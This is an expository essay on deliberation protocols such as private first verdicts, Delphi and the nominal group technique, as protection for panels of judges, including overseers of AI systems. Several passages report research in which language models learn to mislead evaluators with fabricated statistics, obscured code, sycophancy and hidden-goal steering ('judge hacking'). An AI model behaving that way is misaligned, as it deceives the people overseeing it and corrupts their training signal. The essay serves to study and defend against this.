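# Structured deliberation protocols as protection against persuasion and groupthink

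## What are these protocols meant to protect judges from?

A deliberation protocol is a fixed set of rules for how people who must reach a verdict form, exchange and combine their judgments. The rules set when each person commits to an answer, what material they see, who speaks in what role, and whether the group votes, averages or talks until it agrees. Forecasters, intelligence analysts and organisers of citizens' assemblies have used such rules for decades, mostly to keep group members from settling on the same wrong answer. Researchers who work on AI oversight have a newer use for them, because people now have to judge the output of AI systems that can argue for it. Here, a judge is anyone who must decide which answer, argument or output is right or better, and a panel is several judges whose answers are combined into one verdict.

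A hypothetical panel of five non-experts has to decide whether an AI system has answered a history question correctly. The question is whether United States policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or amounted to exploratory research. It comes from a set that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote for experiments with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The system wrongly answers "exploratory research" and will defend that answer for as long as the panel questions it. Any panelist who mistakenly believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will already be inclined to agree.

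Suppose the oldest member, a retired pilot, speaks first and declares that nobody ever sold a ticket on a supersonic aircraft. Two of the others have a vague memory of Concorde, but he seems sure and they let it go. This is influence of the judges on one another, and the AI system could have been switched off by then. The two have conformed: they adopted a view because somebody else held it, whatever his reasons were. (An information cascade, in which each judge quite sensibly copies the earlier ones, can end in the same place without any social pressure.)

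Now suppose the five judges never speak to each other. Each reads and is convinced by the system's fluent account of a research programme, which includes a budget figure the system made up. Here the influence comes from a persuader, a party outside the panel that tries to sway the verdict.

A secret ballot solves the problem of the pilot but not that of the budget figure, because all five judges have read the figure. Majority voting works by cancelling mistakes that go in different directions, and a persuader pushes the judges toward the same mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, five judges who are each right 70% of the time will reach the right majority verdict about 84% of the time, but only about 32% of the time if the persuader's argument lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%. The panel then does worse than any one of its members. If the argument persuades either all five or none,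 their errors are perfectly correlated and five votes carry no more information than one.

A protection against persuasion also may not prevent groupthink. A second AI system can rebut the first, but the two members who gave way to the pilot may well give way to him again.

### Good reasons, manipulation and the cases in between

Judges should want some kinds of influence. If the system had given the right answer and produced a real airline timetable that included supersonic flights, a judge would have had a good reason to change her mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls this rational persuasion. The persuader is open about the goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and the listener changes her mind only if they survive her scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting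 biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting the facts. Deception, a special case of manipulation, is deliberately causing a false belief. The study builds on the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), with room for acts that mix the two.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes a clear case of manipulation. A language model argued that shifting funds towards open-access journals would bring publishers more money, and it supported this with fabricated statistics presented as quotations. The human evaluator agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

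A persuader doesn't have to make anything up, though. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) gave volunteers four scenarios in which an AI had a hidden goal, and the AI achieved it 65.4% of the time when nothing protected the user. In one scenario, an AI broker secretly tries to steer the client into a poor fund that pays a high fee. A broker could attempt that with true statements alone, by choosing which ones to emphasize.

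The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses whether a surgeon manipulates patients by choosing between two equivalent figures to get them to agree to an operation. Patients seem more willing to agree when the surgeon gives the survival rate as 90% than when the surgeon gives the fatality rate as 10%. Defenders reply that the surgeon has to say something, and that even a surgeon who gives both figures must put one first. The encyclopedia counters that unavoidable influence doesn't excuse deliberately steering someone, just as the inevitable jostling on a packed train doesn't excuse a passenger who uses it as cover to shove a rival out of the door.

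Philosophers have not agreed on a test for sorting such cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging and guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that defining it as influence that bypasses reason excludes some real manipulation and includes innocent acts. People accept testimony without consciously reasoning about it, and relying on a shortcut is rational when the shortcut is reliable.

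A rougher definition is enough for designing protocols. Influence is undue when something other than the relevant evidence and reasons, such as status, repetition, order or style, changes the verdict. Experimenters usually measure this by asking questions with known answers and counting how often judges end up wrong, though this misses judges who reach the right answer for a bad reason. Counting manipulative cues in a transcript is no substitute for measuring their effect. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 participants in three countries and found that the frequency of such cues in a model's messages did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

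### Groupthink

Influence among judges has a famous theory of its own. The psychologist Irving Janis, in *Groupthink*, an article from 1971, set out to explain how President Kennedy's very able advisers could have approved the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. His answer was that in a close-knit group the wish for agreement can grow so strong that nobody looks soberly at the alternatives. He listed eight symptoms:

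- an illusion of invulnerability
- shared rationalisations that explain warnings away
- unquestioned belief in the group's own morality
- stereotyped views of the enemy
- direct pressure on anyone who doubts
- self-censorship
- an illusion of unanimity
- "mindguards", members who keep unwelcome information from the rest

The historian Arthur Schlesinger's experience illustrates two of these. He objected to the invasion in a memorandum but said almost nothing in the meetings. When the President's brother Robert heard of his doubts, he told Schlesinger not to push them further.

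Janis put cohesion first among the causes of groupthink and thought it necessary but not sufficient. The others were insulation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a favourite option, the lack of a methodical procedure, members with similar backgrounds and outlooks, and high stress with little hope of finding a better option than the leader's. He recommended remedies based on these causes. The leader should ask every member to voice objections and should withhold his or her own preference. Separate groups should work on the same problem, or one group should split up and compare results. Members should consult trusted colleagues outside the group and invite experts in, and someone should play devil's advocate. The group should also study its rivals' warning signals and hold a second-chance meeting before the decision becomes final.

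Janis attributes his leading case, the Bay of Pigs invasion, to group pressure, but it also involved persuasion from outside the group. The Central Intelligence Agency came up with the invasion plan. By Janis's account, Kennedy let the agency's representatives dominate every meeting and refute each doubt as soon as somebody raised it.

Groupthink theory has done badly in tests. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in a quarter of a century. Researchers rarely found the full pattern, few of the experiments produced the poor decisions that are supposed to characterize groupthink, and no study supported the whole chain from causes through symptoms to defective decision-making. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, judged that researchers had still adequately tested only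 a few of the model's 24 variables.

*Groupthink*, Aldag's 2022 critique for *The Psychologist*, describes an experiment published in 2000 in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 predictions of Janis's model on groups that role-played a decision. Two results were significant in the predicted direction and seven in the opposite one. Park concluded that Janis was partly right. Aldag is not a neutral source, having argued with Fuller in 1993 that Janis generalised widely from a small and restricted sample, but that doesn't easily explain Park's results.

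Some parts of Janis's model have held up better than others, which matters for designing protocols. Esser (1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*. There was little or no support for cohesion, the cause Janis emphasized most, and in one experiment members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more. The evidence for directive leadership was fairly consistent. When leaders announced a preferred solution early, groups proposed and discussed fewer alternatives and tended to go along with the leader, although their members privately agreed less than members of other groups did. There was also some support for poor decision procedures as a cause.

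Historical cases point the same way. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten government decisions and found that agreement-seeking was strongly linked to faults of structure and procedure, but only weakly to cohesion or a stressful situation. They worked from books written by people who knew how each affair had ended, which may have coloured the descriptions. In the drug-trafficking trial of the car maker John DeLorean, the jury showed most of Janis's causes but not the symptoms, and the researchers who studied the case credited its methodical procedure. One jury proves little, but it seems fair to drop the syndrome and keep the narrower claim that discussion suffers when a leader speaks first or the group has no procedure. The evidence for conformity doesn't depend on Janis's theory, because Solomon Asch had already demonstrated it in the 1950s with groups that got people to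 deny what they could plainly see.

### Why AI developers depend on the judges

A swayed panel usually makes one bad decision, but when it is judging an AI system, its verdicts may also shape the system's later behaviour. An overseer is a judge whose verdicts developers use to train, approve or restrict an AI system. The most common arrangement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) notes that automated judges can replace the people. Either way, training rewards truth only to the extent that the judge recognises it.

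Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what follows when judges have a bias. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken. In an idealised form, training reweights the answers that the model would have given anyway:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β stands for how hard the developer optimises. Sycophancy rises exactly when agreement with the user's error correlates positively with that exponential term across the model's original answers. Optimisation can therefore turn a mild preference among judges into a strong habit in the model. Suppose half the original answers agree with the error, and each of these scores one point more than each answer that corrects it. The share of agreeing answers then rises from 50% to about 73% with β at 1, and to about 88% with β at 2.

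Shapira and colleagues also tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer and used the models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring reply out of many made sycophancy worse on those questions and reduced it on the others, so optimisation amplifies whatever the judges reward. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worst where the person who wrote the question rates the replies, since that person may share the misconception. If so, choosing a different person to rate them would give some protection.

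Wen and colleagues measured the effect on people. They trained models on signals that stood in for human approval and then had evaluators check the answers against the clock, with three minutes for a question about a long text and ten for a computer program. Across three set-ups approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely moved. Evaluators also accepted wrong outputs far more often than before:

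| Training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of answers to the same kind of question | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passing two simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Nobody had asked the models to mislead. Some of the wrong programs had become harder to read, yet passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead, they misled people much less, which points to the flawed training signal as the cause. The models were small and the judges were hurried, so the exact figures may not carry over to today's systems, but the incentive to mislead does. Carro and colleagues call it "judge hacking" when a system learns to exploit its judge's biases.

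Research on this problem often studies debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Its proponents hope each system will expose the other's errors, so that a judge who knows less than either can still find the right answer.

In consultancy, the comparison condition, one AI system argues for an assigned answer, and the judge can usually question it before deciding. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a version in which the answer is assigned at random, so the system argues for the wrong one half the time.

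Consultancy models ordinary human feedback, where the judge hears from one system and nobody argues against it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), even human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time when they argued for the wrong answer.

The older protocols apply to the judges themselves. They restrict different things, and most of their designers were thinking about either persuasion or groupthink, but not both.

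| Protocol | Rule | What it restricts | Threat it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private first verdict | Judges record an answer before they talk | Timing | Influence among judges |
| Delphi | Judges answer anonymously in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between | Information, timing, aggregation | Influence among judges |
| Deliberative polling | A random sample reads balanced material, talks in moderated groups and answers privately | Information, roles | Influence among judges; one-sided outside persuasion in part |
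| Devil's advocacy | One member must argue against the favoured answer | Roles | Influence among judges |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Judges check each item of evidence against every hypothesis | Information (how judges set it out) | A judge's own early favourite; an outside persuader only indirectly |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Judges write down standards and weights before they see the material | Timing | Mainly an outside persuader |
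| Answer before advice | Judges answer before they see what the AI recommends | Timing | Outside persuader |
| Masking | Judges do not see the source, or see the argument without its rhetoric | Information | Both, depending on what it hides |

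## Why should judges commit to a view before they talk to each other?

In the simplest of these protocols, each judge commits to a verdict privately before any discussion. Part of the case for it comes from Solomon Asch, who asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Each subject sat with six to eight people working for the experimenter, heard nearly all of them name the same wrong line, and then answered. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 subjects answered wrongly in 36.8% of these trials.

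A meta-analysis by Bond and Smith found an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications of the experiment, most of them with male American students. Franzen and Mader ran a version in Bern in 2021, with five confederates and about 200 students, and found an error rate of 33%. Almost nobody erred when the confederates answered correctly, so the difficulty of judging the lines doesn't explain the errors. The confederates also swayed answers to political questions. On average, the share of students who said yes was 38 percentage points higher when the confederates had all said yes than when they had all said no.

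Most answers were still right, and a real panel rarely contains five people told to agree on a wrong answer. The students also had little reason to care about the lines. When Franzen and Mader paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the error rate fell to 25%. Money may not help with harder questions, though. In an earlier experiment with 90 people, Baron and colleagues found that a reward roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one, perhaps because people rely on others when they badly want to be right and can't work out the answer themselves. That sample was small and other studies of incentives have conflicting results, but people who judge the output of AI systems will often face difficult questions.

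People conform for at least two reasons. They may not want to stand out, or they may think the others know something they don't. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a 1955 variation on Asch's experiment in which Deutsch and Gerard compared subjects who could see each other with subjects who answered anonymously. The anonymous subjects conformed less, but they still conformed. Anonymity removes the embarrassment of disagreeing, but judges can still treat other people's answers as evidence.

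### Information cascades

Treating other people's answers as evidence is often sensible, but it can mislead a whole panel. Suppose judges speak in turn on a question with two answers that seem equally likely at the start. Each judge has a private clue, independent of the others, that points to the right answer two times in three. Each judge hears the earlier verdicts, picks the answer that the evidence favours, and follows her own clue if the evidence is tied.

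The first judge can only follow her clue. If the second judge's clue agrees with her verdict, he repeats it. If his clue disagrees, the evidence is tied and he announces his own. Either way, the first two verdicts reveal both clues, with these probabilities:

- both wrong: 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9
- both right: 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9
- one of each: 4/9

When the first two agree, the third judge knows of two clues for their answer and has at most one against it, so she repeats it whatever her own clue. Her verdict therefore tells the fourth judge nothing new. He is in exactly her position and does the same, and so does everybody after him. When the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the third judge starts afresh. Sooner or later a pair agrees, and the chance that it agrees on the wrong answer is

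(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

A wrong cascade therefore eventually forms 20% of the time. When nine such judges vote in secret, the majority is wrong about 14.5% of the time, compared with about 20.5% when they speak in turn. The gap grows with the size of the panel. With 101 judges, the majority in a secret vote would be wrong less than once in a thousand cases, but if the judges spoke in turn it would still be wrong in one case out of five, because nearly all of them would be repeating what two people said.

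These judges are acting reasonably. The third judge is right 74% of the time if she takes account of the first two verdicts and 67% if she ignores them. Copying makes her own verdict more accurate, but it means the judges after her don't learn her clue.

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997), subjects saw private draws from one of two urns, announced in turn which urn they thought the draws came from, and earned money for a correct guess. When the early guesses leaned towards one urn, rational cascades formed most of the time.

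Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, compared voting in turn with voting independently on questions with two possible answers. When people voted in turn and could see earlier votes, majorities were wrong more often, even though the average individual vote was more accurate, as in the arithmetic above. In one session, the majority was correct on 17 of 25 questions when people voted in turn and on 24 when they voted independently. The difference was usually smaller, and one session ended in a tie, but voting in turn did not produce more correct majorities in any session.

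In a second experiment, held online, 100 people answered each question one after another. According to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, later voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but when the first few people got a difficult question wrong, the wrong majority lasted through all 100 votes.

Earlier experiments found that people gain from revising a vote after seeing other people's independent votes. Frey and van de Rijt argue that this gain turns into a loss when nobody has cast an independent vote first, not that judges should never see each other's votes. The panel with the retired pilot would therefore collect written answers before he speaks, so that the two members who vaguely remember Concorde would have their doubts on paper for him and the others to see.

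### Errors that the judges share

Voting in secret doesn't remove errors that the judges already share, and the effect of these on an average is easy to work out. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's error, ρ the correlation between the errors of any two judges, and n the number of judges. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

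σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The variance of the panel's average is σ²/n when ρ is zero, so it shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If ρ is positive, it shrinks only towards ρσ². With ρ at 0.3, for example, a panel of five has 44% of a single judge's variance, a panel of fifty has about 31%, and no panel gets below 30%. Even an unlimited number of such judges would reduce the variance only about as much as three and a third independent ones.

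The floor is the variance of the error that all the judges share. Each judge's error has a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part. Averaging cancels the private parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. The error that the invented budget figure causes in every judge is in the shared part, so adding more judges doesn't reduce it. The formula counts only variance, so it understates the panel's error when a persuader adds a constant bias by always pushing towards the same wrong answer. A larger panel then makes the wrong verdict look more secure.

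A private first verdict stops conversation from raising the correlation between judges (ρ), but it can't lower any correlation that already existed. Judges with different sources or background knowledge would help more with that than extra judges who have read the same page.

### What happens when judges then compare answers

Three well-known experiments have conflicting results on whether judges should see each other's answers. Participants in all three answered privately first, so the conflict is about what should happen after that.

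Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, ran a laboratory experiment with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve. Each student sat in a cubicle and estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. Between estimates, the students saw the group's average, every individual estimate, or, in the control condition, nothing. They earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with each other.

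When the students saw other people's estimates, their own became much less varied and they grew more confident, but the error of the group's combined estimate barely changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, which made that range a worse guide for an outsider.

Lorenz and colleagues analysed this with an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem, in which all errors are squared:

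error of the group's average = average error of its members − diversity

Diversity here means the variance of the estimates around the group's average. Suppose the true value is 100 and two judges estimate 80 and 130. Their average is 105, so the group's squared error is 25, which equals the members' average squared error of 650 minus a diversity of 625. Suppose they then talk and revise their estimates to 100 and 110. The average is still 105 and the group's squared error is still 25, but diversity has dropped from 625 to 25 and the members' average squared error from 650 to 50.

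That example is also the main objection to the word "undermine". If diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate, and Becker notes that Farrell's reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. But the group lost a warning sign. Before the exchange, anyone could see from the gap between 80 and 130 that the judges didn't really know. A developer who sees only the answers judges give after an exchange can't treat the closeness of those answers as evidence that they are right.

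The Zurich result surprised some researchers who knew the Delphi method. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), a response to Lorenz and colleagues, cites earlier work in which feedback between rounds improved accuracy.

Becker's dissertation includes a larger experiment, first published with colleagues in 2017, in which guesses became more accurate after people saw those of others. It had 1,360 participants, some of them in online networks of 40, who guessed things like the number of sweets in a jar. Those in networks first guessed privately, then saw the average guess of the people they were connected to and could revise twice. In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the average individual error fell by 23%, and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. The accuracy of the mean did not change significantly in a control group that revised without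 seeing other guesses. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size.

The gain came about because people who were close to the truth revised their guesses less than the others did, so the group's guesses shifted towards theirs. In a second kind of network, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anybody else. The error of the mean fell by 43% when that person's guess pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

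Later evidence supports Becker's explanation more strongly than it supports the average gain. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) recruited 4,000 people in groups of 20 and compared exchanging numbers with free discussion in a chat room. Exchanging numbers made the average more accurate in only 45% of groups, no better than chance. Groups improved when their more accurate members were more stubborn, and got worse when the reverse was true. A persuader that makes the judges it misleads especially confident would presumably make the panel less accurate by the same mechanism.

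Discussion improved 54% of groups, but Becker and colleagues found that its effect varied with how many members had started on the same side of the group's average as the truth. It helped 69% of groups in which most members had started on that side, but only 40% of those in which most had started on the wrong side. The starting point made little difference to groups that exchanged only numbers. The researchers think this is because conversation lets a few people dominate. Groups were much more likely to improve when their most talkative member had started on the right side, and talkative members were hardly any more accurate than quiet ones.

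Unequal influence can sometimes help a group, however. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those of Lorenz and Becker. If first guesses cluster evenly around a centre, groups do better when everyone has equal influence. If a few people guess far too high, they pull up the average, and a group may do better when one ordinary member has extra influence. The Zurich students' average guess for the population density of Switzerland, for example, was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. Their median guess, 130, was much closer, so a panel with this problem can take the median without giving anyone extra influence. The finding applies only to numerical estimates, because a choice between two answers can't produce extreme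 guesses.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already used a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion, that whether influence helps a group depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy.

The best result for face-to-face discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), which reports an experiment with the 5,180 people attending a public event. Everyone privately answered eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

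Individual error fell by 31% after the discussions. On the questions nobody had discussed, a second attempt reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so the gain didn't come from having more time to think. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 private first answers. Navajas and colleagues tried seven simple rules for combining the first answers, including the median and a confidence-weighted average, and none did as well as the groups. In a smaller follow-up, participants mostly reported that they had shared arguments and reasoned together, though people may misjudge how their own group reached its answer.

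Discussion narrowed opinion within each group but pushed the groups further apart. Averaging across groups could therefore still cancel errors, and the averaged revised answers of five people from five different groups were more accurate than the averaged first answers of the whole auditorium. A single group did much worse, and its agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first answers. The evidence therefore favors several small panels that discuss a question separately over one panel that talks until it agrees. Janis also recommended separate groups, for other reasons. Small panels may also be practical for AI oversight, since Carro and colleagues used panels of only three or four people to keep the process efficient when they studied voting and discussion among judges of AI debates.

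The three experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Comparing answers helps when the better-informed judges stick to their answers, nobody dominates by talking most, and errors still differ enough between people or groups to cancel out. When a group of twelve converges on its own average, its members' errors no longer differ much, so they have little to gain from comparing answers.

### When only discussion can find the answer

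When people estimate the height of a tower, each person's answer roughly sums up what that person knows. Other questions require combining facts that different people hold, and a secret vote on those questions can fail completely.

Suppose all five panelists know the same two facts in favour of the wrong answer to the question about supersonic aircraft. Five other facts favour the right answer, and each panelist knows a different one of them. Each panelist therefore knows two facts for the wrong answer and one for the right answer, and privately votes for the wrong one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the votes are independent and unanimous even though the panel as a whole has five facts for the right answer and two for the wrong one.

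*How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) reviews why discussion often fails to improve a group's decision. In experiments that began with Stasser and Titus in 1985, groups often did no better than they would have by adding up their members' initial preferences. Part of the reason is that facts are more likely to come up when more members know them. If each of five panelists has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one panelist knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all five know has an 83% chance. People also give more weight to a fact that somebody else can confirm, so facts that only one panelist knows count for less even when they do come up.

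First preferences can also lead to bad decisions, which is the best argument against asking judges to commit early. In an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, people often stuck to a wrong first choice even after receiving all the information they needed to correct it. A judge who has written down a verdict may feel inclined to defend it. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that just telling people what the other group members preferred made their decisions worse.

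That last result seems to contradict the finding that people gain from seeing each other's independent votes. The difference probably lies in the task. When each vote reflects a separate clue, the votes are useful evidence, but in a hidden profile they all reflect the same misleading facts, and seeing them only makes people more confident. Judges seldom know in advance which kind of question they have, so a reasonable compromise is for them to write down their verdicts but keep them sealed until everyone has said what they know.

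Instructing groups in how to avoid this problem has had mixed results. In three studies, researchers told groups to hold back their preferences at first and concentrate on gathering information. The groups discussed more information in all three, but decisions improved in only one of the two studies that measured their quality. Klocke trained groups to recognise the two biases, using an exercise to demonstrate them. Those groups also discussed more information but did not make better decisions.

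Other changes did improve decisions. In one experiment, group members were told who was the expert on what, and in another, face-to-face groups ranked all the options instead of choosing one. Real disagreement at the start also helped, even when no member favoured the right answer. A sealed first vote at least shows whoever runs the panel whether the members disagree.

### The nominal group technique

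The nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, puts private work and discussion into a fixed order. Its name comes from its opening stage, when the members are a group in name only. Organisations mostly use it to collect and rank ideas, but a panel can use it to collect evidence about an answer:

1. A facilitator states the question, and the members write down their points silently and alone.
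2. Each member in turn reads out one point, which the facilitator writes on a board. Nobody comments. They go round until nobody has anything to add.
3. The group takes the points one at a time and asks what each means and whether it is sound. The facilitator keeps the group moving so that no single point or person takes up all the time.
4. Each member privately ranks or scores the options, and the facilitator adds up the results. Some versions allow a further discussion and a second vote.

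Members start by writing in silence, before they have heard from the pilot. Going round the table then addresses the problem of hidden profiles, because a fact that only one person knows can come out without that person having to decide to speak up. The group puts evidence on the board before anyone states a preference, and the private vote at the end lets members disagree without saying so aloud.

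But if all five panelists read the invented budget figure beforehand, it will probably be among the first items listed on the board, and in the third step the other four will be able to confirm it.

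## Does the Delphi method give better judgments than open discussion?

The Delphi method keeps judges apart and hides who said what, whereas the nominal group technique puts them all in one room, where everyone can see who made each point. Delphi comes from the RAND Corporation. According to Khodyakov, in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, RAND wanted a way in the early 1950s to get a reliable consensus from experts on questions where there was no hard evidence. RAND had long-term forecasting in mind, but nearly two-thirds of the roughly 20,000 articles that use or discuss the method have appeared in medical journals.

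*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual Delphi procedure. A facilitator sends every panelist the same question, and each answers alone, often with reasons or a level of confidence. The facilitator then sends back a summary of the answers without names, and the panelists answer again, keeping or changing their earlier answers. After the last round, the facilitator combines the final answers into one, usually weighting them equally.

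Some Delphi studies stop when answers hardly change from one round to the next, some when the panel agrees, and some after a number of rounds fixed at the start. Stopping when answers are stable allows a panel to finish with two camps, whereas requiring agreement means asking dissenters the same question until they give in, which works against the purpose of avoiding conformity.

Anonymity helps people like the two panelists who vaguely remembered Concorde. They can disagree with the pilot's claim without knowing it is his, and he can drop it without losing face. But anonymity also hides who knows the subject, and Khodyakov notes that panelists often want to know something about the others to make sense of their answers. A RAND variant from the 1990s therefore adds a meeting between two rounds of ratings, which gives up anonymity and limits the panel to 18 people. ExpertLens, an online system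 that Khodyakov helped develop, lets panelists discuss the first round on anonymous message boards instead.

### What the panelists see between rounds

According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, the summary can be individual estimates, a statistic such as the median, or a set of arguments. Much depends on this choice, as an invented example shows.

Five panelists estimate what percentage of an AI system's references are made up. The true figure is 40%. Four of them judge by how plausible the references look and write 5, 8, 10 and 12. The fifth looked up twenty references and couldn't find eight, so she writes 40.

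Suppose the facilitator reports only the median, which is 10. The fifth panelist learns that her estimate is far from it, the other four see no reason to doubt theirs, and everybody moves halfway towards the median. Now suppose the facilitator also passes on the panelists' reasons. The four learn that somebody has checked, and they move halfway towards her figure while she stays where she is.

| | Estimates | Median | Mean |
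|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 5, 8, 10, 12, 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Second round, after seeing the median alone | 7.5, 9, 10, 11, 25 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Second round, after seeing the reasons | 22.5, 24, 25, 26, 40 | 25 | 27.5 |

When panelists see only the median, it stays 30 points off, but the gap between the highest and lowest estimates halves. The panel looks more certain because the one member who was right has moved further than anyone else. When panelists also see the reasons, the median's error falls to 15 points. Real panelists wouldn't all move halfway, but the problem doesn't depend on that. A median doesn't show why anyone chose a number, so panelists can't tell a careful outlier from a careless one.

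Sharing reasons can also spread mistakes. Suppose the true figure were 10% and the fifth panelist had based her estimate of 40% on an audit that a persuader had invented. The same feedback would have passed the invented audit on to everyone else.

### Delphi against averages and meetings

Rowe and Wright's 1999 paper, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, counted the results of studies that compared Delphi with other group methods. Delphi did better than freely interacting groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. It did better than statistical groups in twelve studies and worse in two, again with two ties. In a statistical group, people answer once, alone, and the researcher averages their answers. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

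Delphi seems to give better judgments than open discussion, but this conclusion is tentative because it rests on eight studies and a count that ignores how large each difference was. In most of the studies that made the comparison, Delphi also did better than a plain average of judgments from a single private round, so privacy alone doesn't explain why it works.

A later experiment suggests that the advantage over meetings is small. Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, had 227 people answer ten factual questions whose answers were percentages, with 11 groups using each method. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a given answer proves right, and the price serves as the group's estimate. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four methods. Delphi was as accurate as face-to-face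 meetings on eight questions and more accurate on two. It was also more accurate than the average of individual estimates, while nominal groups and markets improved little on that average.

With 11 groups per method, the experiment could have missed modest differences. Its participants also did not hold separate pieces of information about the questions, so it can't show which method is best for a hidden profile. Participants preferred talking in person and found face-to-face meetings and nominal groups cooperative and effective, but their satisfaction may not reflect how well they judged.

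Rowe and Wright's more basic worry was that the typical laboratory Delphi differs too much from the original idea to support general conclusions about the method. Researchers had not properly controlled the panelists' expertise or the kind of feedback they received. For instance, a study in which students guess figures from an almanac and see only a median would provide little evidence about specialists who exchange reasons. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published alongside the review, adds that validation studies were few and often failed to describe the relevant conditions.

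Rowe and Wright thought that a Delphi study that followed the ideal specification might do better than the laboratory versions. They may be right, but a defender of almost any procedure could say the same about its disappointing trials, so the idea would need to be tested in an experiment.

### Who changes their mind

Bolger and Wright (2011) argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that a Delphi panel can gain accuracy only if answers move towards the truth overall and panelists who are further from the truth change their answers more than those who are closer. They call this virtuous opinion change. Becker found the same mechanism in his online networks, where the people with the best guesses revised them least.

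The Delphi rules don't guarantee better judgments. People usually give too much weight to their own opinion and too little to other people's, so a panelist who is badly wrong may not change their answer. Deutsch and Gerard found that people still conform when they are anonymous, so panelists who do change their answers may follow the majority or whoever sounds most confident. Bolger and Wright point out that a confident answer can signal status even when nobody knows who wrote it, and that pressure to agree with the majority can make the panel less accurate when a minority has a good point. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes an experiment with a Delphi-like procedure in which social influence was still substantial even though people saw only a summary of the group's answers.

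The most serious objection to Delphi is that the panelists' final agreement may be conformity to the number they were given as feedback. To address this, Bolger and Wright propose collecting detailed reasons from the panelists, using those as the feedback instead, and having every panelist evaluate each reason.

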